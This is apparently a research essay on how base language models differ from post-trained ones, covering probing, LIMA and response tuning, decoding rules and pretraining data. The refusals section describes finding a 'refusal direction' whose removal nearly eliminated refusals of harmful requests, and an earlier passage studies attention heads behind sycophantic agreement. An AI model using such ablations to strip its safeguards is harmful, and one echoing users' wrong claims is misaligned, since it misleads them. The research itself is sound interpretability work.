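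The models' own answers were often much worse. The study measures them with d′, which is 0 at chance, negative if the model ranks false statements as truer than true ones, and at most 4.54 in this test. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 reached the maximum, while OLMo 2's scored 0.80 and Apertus's scored −0.88. The last two may have ignored the "not" and responded to whether the city and the country belong together. A probe trained on statements without negation made the same mistake in these models.

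A researcher could not have predicted from the probes' scores that two of these models would answer so badly. The same could be true of the base models in Kwon's study, since their score of 0.99 doesn't measure what they would have written next.

The study's other task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Probes did this well, but on short chat messages a classifier that counted words did slightly better than the typical probe. The models' answers were often close to chance. In some models, a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to label people's chat messages as AI-written and the AI's as human-written. A probe can learn features that distinguish a category only in one collection of texts, which is a reason to test Kwon's probes on messages that someone else has written.

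A model can also use a representation to a greater or lesser degree. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads that help a model agree with an incorrect answer asserted in the prompt. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Part of the difference arises because the heads were chosen for being strongest after post-training, but the base model already had some of the mechanism without being trained to please a user.

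Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for the related claim that a model plans a word before writing it. They require an internal state that causes the model to write both the later word and a context that suits it. By this standard, being able to read the word in advance isn't enough, because a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but isn't planning.

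The experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had a state for "accountant" that made it write "an" instead of "a", and removing the state made this less likely. With rhyming couplets, changing the state for a rhyme often changed the final word but didn't make the rest of the line lead up to the new word any better. To pass the same kind of test, a state for gratitude should make the whole letter read like a thank-you note, not just add the word "thank".

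### Whose wish does the probe read?

At best, a probe on a base model detects what the implied author wants, not what the person who typed the prompt wants. If the landlord typed the tenant's line into the same model out of curiosity, the activations would be the same as when the tenant typed it.

This difference doesn't appear in Kwon's messages, because the person described in each message is also its supposed sender. A requester could instead be a novelist who needs a tactless reply to a proud craftsman. Representing the craftsman's wish for praise could help a base model write that reply.

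The probe may also be detecting what the network predicts will come next, rather than what the writer wants. It uses the activations at the point where the reply is about to begin, and a model trained to predict text is likely to represent what comes next. In most documents, a person who asks for blunt criticism then gets it, so the network might represent "criticism comes next" without representing that anybody wants it.

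In the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the wish for recognition perfectly, even though about a third of the replies ignored it. If the model's internal state represented only the coming reply, the probe should have made errors in those cases. Kwon did not make this comparison for the base models.

### An experiment with warm and cold radiators

To show that a represented intention drives gap-filling, an experiment on a base model would have to connect a clue in the prompt, a state in the network and the text that follows. It should use a checkpoint from before any instruction data, such as Trinity-Large-TrueBase. The tenant's note would work like this:

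1. Each prompt describes the radiators as warm again since Tuesday or cold since Tuesday, then ends with identical words that introduce the tenant's note. No prompt mentions thanks or complaints. The experimenter generates many notes from each and counts how many give thanks.
2. A probe learns to read the tenant's purpose from prompts about taps, locks and windows, and is then applied to the heating. It has to beat word counts, averaged word vectors and a network with random weights.
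3. The experimenter runs a prompt with cold radiators but replaces the part of the activations along the probe's direction with its value from a prompt with warm ones. Everything else stays as it was. The reverse swap should make thank-you notes rarer after warm radiators.
4. Random directions of the same size, and directions for politeness and cheerfulness, go through the same procedure.

Changing only one direction matters because copying the network's entire final state would also copy its prediction of the next word. The note would then change regardless of what the network represented about the tenant.

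The size of the effect is easy to express. If p(warm) and p(cold) are the shares of thank-you notes after the two ordinary prompts, and p(swap) is the share after the swap into a cold prompt, then the swap has transferred

[p(swap) − p(cold)] / [p(warm) − p(cold)]

of the difference. *Represented but misread* uses the same kind of measure for swaps between versions of a model. With invented shares of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.38, the result is 0.6, so the direction would account for about 60% of the effect of the clue. If random directions transferred almost nothing, this would be good evidence that the network uses the state to choose the kind of note.

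The experimenter would also have to read the notes. The radiators are still cold in the altered run, so a grateful tenant might thank the landlord for sending an engineer. If the notes described the heating as working, the swap would have changed a fact about the flat rather than the tenant's purpose.

The last step is to separate what the tenant wants from what the document is likely to contain. In half the prompts, the tenant's flatmate writes the note and disagrees with him about it.

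| What the tenant wants | Who writes the note | Likely note |
|---|---|---|
| To thank the landlord | The tenant | Thanks |
| To thank the landlord | His flatmate, still angry about the cold week | Complaint |
| To complain | The tenant | Complaint |
| To complain | His flatmate, whose own room is warm | Thanks |

A probe that detects the tenant's wish should give the same output for the first two rows, although the notes differ. A probe that detects only the coming text should group the first row with the last. If the probe does detect the wish, changing the model's internal state for that wish should alter the tenant's own notes much more than his flatmate's. That would show that the base model represents what a person wants and uses it to predict what that person writes. If the angry flatmate's notes also became grateful whenever the tenant wanted them to be, the model would be producing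 what the tenant wants instead of the likely text. Training a model only to predict documents gives no reason to expect this.

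## Why does so little training turn a base model into an instruction follower?

A post-trained model will usually answer "Write a note to my landlord about the heating" with a note, without the tenant having to build a scaffold first. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but developers can produce this change in a base model with about a thousand solved examples. LIMA, a well-known collection, has 1,030. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about landlords or letters, so most of what the tuned model writes must come from pretraining.

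### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues, who designed the URIAL prompt, compared post-trained models with their own base versions. They had the post-trained model answer a request, taking its most probable token at every step. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and recorded where the post-trained model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions.

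Over 1,000 requests, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In one example from the Llama 2 7B models, the base model's top choices included the correct answer, "Chihuahua", and most of the information about the dog's size. The two models differed mostly on words that set the style of a reply, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". The pattern was similar for two other pairs of models.

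The two versions also agreed more as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's chosen token was on average among the base model's top five, and towards the end the base model could give it a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

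### Why 77.7% overstates the similarity

In this comparison, the base model never had to start an answer. At position 50, its context already contains 49 tokens of a good answer, which settle what type of document it is continuing. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can answer fluently after the words "Thank you for asking! The". Those words work like the tenant's reply marker, since hardly any worksheet or list of chores would contain them at that point. The percentages therefore measure how well a base model continues an answer, and are little evidence of how often it would start one.

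Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the base model gives the first a probability of 0.001 and each of the others a probability of 1. The base model and the instruction-tuned model could agree at 99 of the 100 positions, but the base model would produce this answer from the bare request only once in a thousand runs on average.

The actual disagreement rate is 22.3% of tokens. If the disagreements fell at random, a base model that always took its most probable token would depart from the post-trained answer at about the fifth token on average (1 / 0.223 ≈ 4.5), and from then on it would be continuing a different text. The departure would tend to happen sooner because disagreements are more common early in the answer.

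Part of the agreement also has nothing to do with requests, because any two good predictors of English will agree on the second half of a long word, or on "of" after "instead".

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw a comparison with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still be very hard to work out which of its moves to change, and how. Differences can be few without being simple, so the researchers tested separately whether they were simple.

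### Training on answers alone

Ordinary instruction tuning raises P(response | instruction) over a set of examples. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA with an empty string, so the models were trained on 1,030 good answers but no requests. They call this response tuning.

They then compared each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model on the requests in AlpacaEval, where another language model judges which of two answers is better. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The Llama 2 7B base model won 2.4% of its comparisons, and the response-tuned version won 43.3%. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

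Two checks ruled out easy explanations. The user and assistant labels in the prompts might have suggested what to do, but the response-tuned Llama model still had a win rate of 41.8% when the labels were A and B. Some LIMA answers also restate the request before answering it. After GPT-4 rewrote the 99 answers it had identified as doing this, the response-tuned OLMo model had a win rate of 43.3%.

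A base model can learn to answer requests from answers alone if it already connects the two. To test for this connection, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether a model, given a request, assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to another request. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test compares raw probabilities, which favour short answers whatever the request, so it probably understates how well the models match answers to requests.

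A base model can pass this test and still almost never answer, because both answers may be much less probable than another question. Suppose that, after a request, the right answers have a total probability of 0.01, answers to other requests have 0.0001, and text that answers nothing has the rest. If tuning multiplies the weight of every answer by 1,000, the right answers rise to about 0.90 and answers to other requests rise only to about 0.01, even though the training didn't need to show which answer belongs to which request.

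### Poems, recipes and chess games

Hewitt and colleagues next trained base models on prompt-response pairs, with each model seeing only one narrow task. The poetry model was trained on 571 poems, each preceded by "Write a poem called" and the poem's title. The other tasks were school mathematics, recipes, short Python programs and chess games. The table shows how often each model beat the version tuned on LIMA.

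| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The Llama model tuned only on poems gave sensible answers to many other kinds of requests, about ten times as often as the base model by this measure. The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for this model, but the results section reports that figure for the model tuned on mathematics. The difference between the two models' scores is too small to matter here.

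These models weren't good assistants. With a win rate of 23%, they lost about three out of four comparisons to a model tuned on 1,030 examples. But Hewitt and colleagues treat a win rate above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses, and by that standard the models did follow instructions.

The models' answers still showed traces of their narrow training. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, and then gave a partly coherent answer. The mathematics-tuned model often ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a whole number, as the solutions in its training data do. On requests very similar to its training problems, it followed their style completely.

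A set of poems, each placed after its title, fits both the rule "write a poem" and the broader rule "do what the line above asks". The tenant's two complaints to his landlord also fit more than one rule. In four of the five tasks, the models behaved as if they had learned the broader rule, which suggests that pretraining had already inclined them toward it.

The chess-tuned models almost always produced a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, so the first tokens are easy to learn. The prompts may also have contributed, since each contained only two players' ratings, with no instruction.

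### Three rules and no training

To see how simple the change could be, Hewitt and colleagues left the Llama 2 7B base model untrained and adjusted its predictions with a small program. For a token w after the text x, the new probability is

P_new(w | x) = P_base(w | x) × P_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program gives each token a score and turns the scores into P_rules with a softmax, so adding s to a score multiplies the token's weight by e^s. It has three rules:

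1. The score of the end-of-text token rises steadily with the length of the response. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the chance of stopping by about 400 before rescaling.
2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I" gets −5, which divides its weight by about 150, and "should" gets −6. The symbols that open the chat labels get −4. Bullet points, headings, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.
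3. Every token that has already appeared in the response gets −1.5, which divides its weight by about 4.5.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of its comparisons, about as many as the best model trained on one task. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second, and 14.3% without the third.

None of the rules depends on what the request says, so any connection between the request and the answer must come from the base model. The rules mainly make continuations other than an answer less likely. The penalties on "I" and "should" reduce needless refusals, the penalty on the labels makes the model less likely to start another turn, and the first rule stops the text before it moves on to something else.

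The experiment shows that a simple change is enough, but not that such a change is easy to find. Hewitt and colleagues chose the words after seeing how base models fail, and used a separate set of 56 requests to adjust the scores. The third rule may also help for a reason unrelated to instructions, since it works much like the repetition penalty used with URIAL.

### Does training add an ability or change the document type?

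One explanation for these results is that a base model can already answer requests. Another is that training only makes the model expect a document in which a request gets an answer. The two are compatible because they concern different parts of the mixture formula. The ability to write a suitable answer, which doesn't require any aim to help, belongs to P(c | x, t), the chance of a continuation given the prompt and the type of document. The expectation that an answer will follow belongs to P(t | x), the chance of that type of document given the prompt.

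The experiments suggest that a base model needs both an existing connection between requests and answers and some further change to become an instruction follower. Response tuning and the three rules could not work without that connection, but the base models had it from the start and still lost nearly every comparison.

In the tenant's example, chat transcripts had a probability of 0.1, and a note followed in 95% of them. If training multiplies their weight by 100 and changes nothing else, their probability rises to 0.92 and the chance of a note rises from 0.195 to 0.88. Still only one note in ten gives thanks, so the chance of the note the tenant wants is about 0.09. A thousand examples can make the model treat the prompt as part of a chat transcript, but they contain no information about his radiators.

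The word "only" in the second explanation is too strong. Models tuned on LIMA's requests and responses still beat models tuned on the responses alone, winning about 57% of their comparisons, so the paired examples seem to teach something about matching answers to requests. Real assistants also get far more post-training than LIMA provides, and the experiments with small datasets don't show how much of an assistant's skill comes from that additional training.

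### Refusals before any safety training

A third explanation is that the models' pretraining data already contained many conversations with AI assistants. People have posted ChatGPT's answers online since OpenAI released it in November 2022. Refusals are a useful test of this explanation because researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse in post-training.

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted the outputs that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests.

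To find the mechanism behind refusals, Kissane and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction". Adding this direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing it almost eliminated refusals. The researchers conclude that, in these two models, chat training strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built.

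LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and many of Qwen's and Gemma's resembled a chat assistant's. Removing the refusal direction from LLaMA 1 did not stop it from refusing.

A follow-up in the comments tested Pythia 12B, a base model whose training data is public and predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't do the task.

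Another commenter points out that assistants often turn down harmful instructions, so a model that predicts what an assistant would say should sometimes refuse. A reply adds that the same model would probably give a "henchman" fewer scruples. On this account, the model infers from the label what kind of character is speaking. Chatbot transcripts in the training data would explain why newer base models refuse in such a familiar style, but a model can refuse without having been trained on them.

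### What a chat template reveals

Chat assistants receive each conversation in a template whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Ordinary web pages don't contain these markers, so a base model that handles them correctly has probably seen them in training.

Kissane and colleagues found that the Qwen base model had no trouble with Qwen's template, but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's. Gemma produced usable answers only after the researchers added colons and changed the label "model" to "assistant".

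One commenter attributes the difference to the pretraining data. The technical report for Qwen2, the next generation, describes pretraining on text written by Qwen 1.5 models and on "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The commenter suspects that Qwen 1.5 was trained on similar data, though its developers hadn't said so. The Gemma 2 developers had filtered unsafe text out of their pretraining data, which could affect refusals without teaching the model a template.

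The test works better in one direction than the other. A base model that fails with one template may still have seen plenty of instructions in another format. Liu and colleagues give a striking example with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers used question-and-answer pairs in pretraining. They averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2% |
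| Qwen's chat template | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 23.8% |
| A conversation in the format used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0% |

If a researcher had tried only the last format, the model would have looked incapable of answering questions.

### Instruction data in recent pretraining

Instruction data in pretraining would make Hewitt and colleagues' results less surprising, and they had no guarantee that Llama 2 was trained without it. They therefore also tested OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers hadn't intentionally put any instruction data in its pretraining, and got similar results. This is good evidence that a small amount of tuning can work without instruction data being deliberately added to pretraining, although the web pages would have included some question-and-answer text.

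Its successors couldn't serve as the same kind of control. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists questions from Stack Exchange and FLAN, a large collection of instructions and answers, in OLMo 2's midtraining, a final stretch of pretraining on selected data.

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full recipe for the next generation. Of about 100 billion midtraining tokens, 5.0% came from FLAN and 1.1% from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset made for instruction tuning. The Tulu 3 portion alone has 1.45 million documents, about 1,400 times the number of examples in LIMA. About 8% more was worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. The developers included these data to prepare the model for post-training.

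Even the ordinary web pages in Olmo 3's training data were filtered in a way that favoured text resembling an assistant's answers. The developers trained a quality filter whose positive examples included two large collections of chatbot conversations. They then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A web page about boilers that reads like a helpful reply would therefore have been more likely to be included and repeated than a rambling forum post on the same subject.

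*FineInstructions* (2026) rewrites whole pretraining collections as instructions with answers, about three pairs per document. The larger set has roughly 300 billion tokens, and its pairs use a plain layout with the labels "Instruction" and "Answer". A model trained only on such pairs would answer almost anything in that layout just by predicting how the document continues.

Recent base models follow many instructions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B-Base scored 49.0% and InternLM2.5-20B-Base 51.1% on IFEval, which tests models on instructions that a program can check were followed. Further training on worked mathematics problems at first lowered the Qwen model's score, to 29.4% after 20 steps and 35.4% after 40.

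In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics made Llama 2 much better at following instructions in general. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't comparable. But a model that already follows many instructions has less to gain from a narrow task, and the style of that task may interfere with what it could do before.

### Models trained on text from before chatbots

The best way to test the third explanation is to use base models trained on text that never mentions chatbots. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931.

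Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM and talkie about historical events, in the form "Do you know about the following event", followed by a request to explain it and give the year. For events before each model's cutoff, they counted the answers that added at least one correct detail not already in the question. The TypewriterLM base model gave such an answer for 6.1% of events and the talkie base model for 8.8%. These scores don't show how often each model simply continued the text, because wrong answers and failures to answer both lower the score.

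Luo and colleagues then tuned TypewriterLM on 1,030 examples, built like LIMA's but with answers drawn from old documents. Its score rose to 20.5%. A separate version tuned on 287,860 examples scored 20.3%, though it was more often right about the year as well (6.2% against 3.6%). The larger set had about 280 times as many examples, but training went through it once and through the smaller set 15 times.

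The version tuned on the small set also won 46.5% of its comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller model pretrained on pre-1900 text and tuned on answers from modern language models. On IFEval it did about as well as GPT-1900 but significantly worse than the tuned talkie. So about a thousand examples can teach some instruction following to a model with practically no assistant transcripts in its pretraining, which is strong evidence that such transcripts aren't necessary.

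However, Claude, a modern assistant, wrote the instructions for the 1,030 examples, although the answers could use only words from the old source texts and a short list of function words. Some later text also slipped through the filters, and an earlier version of TypewriterLM contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a government journal that had begun publication long before 1913 and was unlikely to contain chatbot conversations.

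Old books also contain plenty of requests and replies, in catechisms, printed debates and court records. When Levine and colleagues turned talkie into a conversation partner, they took their first instruction data from old etiquette books, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing manuals. A letter-writing manual describes an occasion for writing and then gives a suitable letter, which is very close to what the tenant is asking for.

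After this first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's answers only 2.0 out of 5 for following instructions. Further training that used Claude's judgements raised the rating to 3.4. The tuned talkie's score of 53.3% on the historical events is therefore partly due to a modern assistant's influence. An earlier, smaller version even began answering in lists after this training.

Existing models allow a closer test. talkie-lm's listing, *talkie 13b*, includes a second base model with the same architecture and amount of computation, trained on modern web text. An experimenter could tune both models on the same pairs from old letter-writing manuals and compare how many examples each needs. If the modern model needed far fewer, the reason might be the text about assistants in its training data, but it might also be that its training text is cleaner, since the text from the old books contains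 many scanning errors.

Removing only the text about AI would avoid that problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with a list of blocked terms, and found less misaligned behaviour in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. Pretraining text about AI can therefore affect how models behave as assistants. Comparing the same models could show whether it also affects how easily they learn to answer requests.

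### What counts as a base model now?

*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test the reasoning of base models, follows Marks and colleagues in defining base models as those without post-training. It also lists synthetic datasets among the usual pretraining material. Under this definition, a model without post-training is a base model whatever its training data contained, so Olmo 3 Base and a model trained entirely on the pairs from *FineInstructions* both qualify.

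Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, treat OpenAI's davinci-002 as their most important base model because its training data is relatively free of text written by other models. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated steel made before the first atomic tests. They couldn't rule out model-written text in the training data of newer base models, including Llama 3.1.

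In one experiment, each model received the first 500 words of a text to continue. The base models, among them the largest Llama 3.1, continued it without any instruction. The post-trained models tended to treat the passage as a task, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, unless a system prompt told them to continue it. A modern base model can thus still act as a plain text predictor when the prompt is half an essay, even if it would answer a question much as an assistant does.

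Researchers who study gap-filling therefore need to do more than call a model "base". They need to name the exact checkpoint, say what instruction data the model had been trained on by then, and give the layout of the prompt. A neat, friendly note to the landlord from davinci-002 would be better evidence of what ordinary text teaches than the same note from Olmo 3, which was trained on more than a million instruction examples in midtraining.
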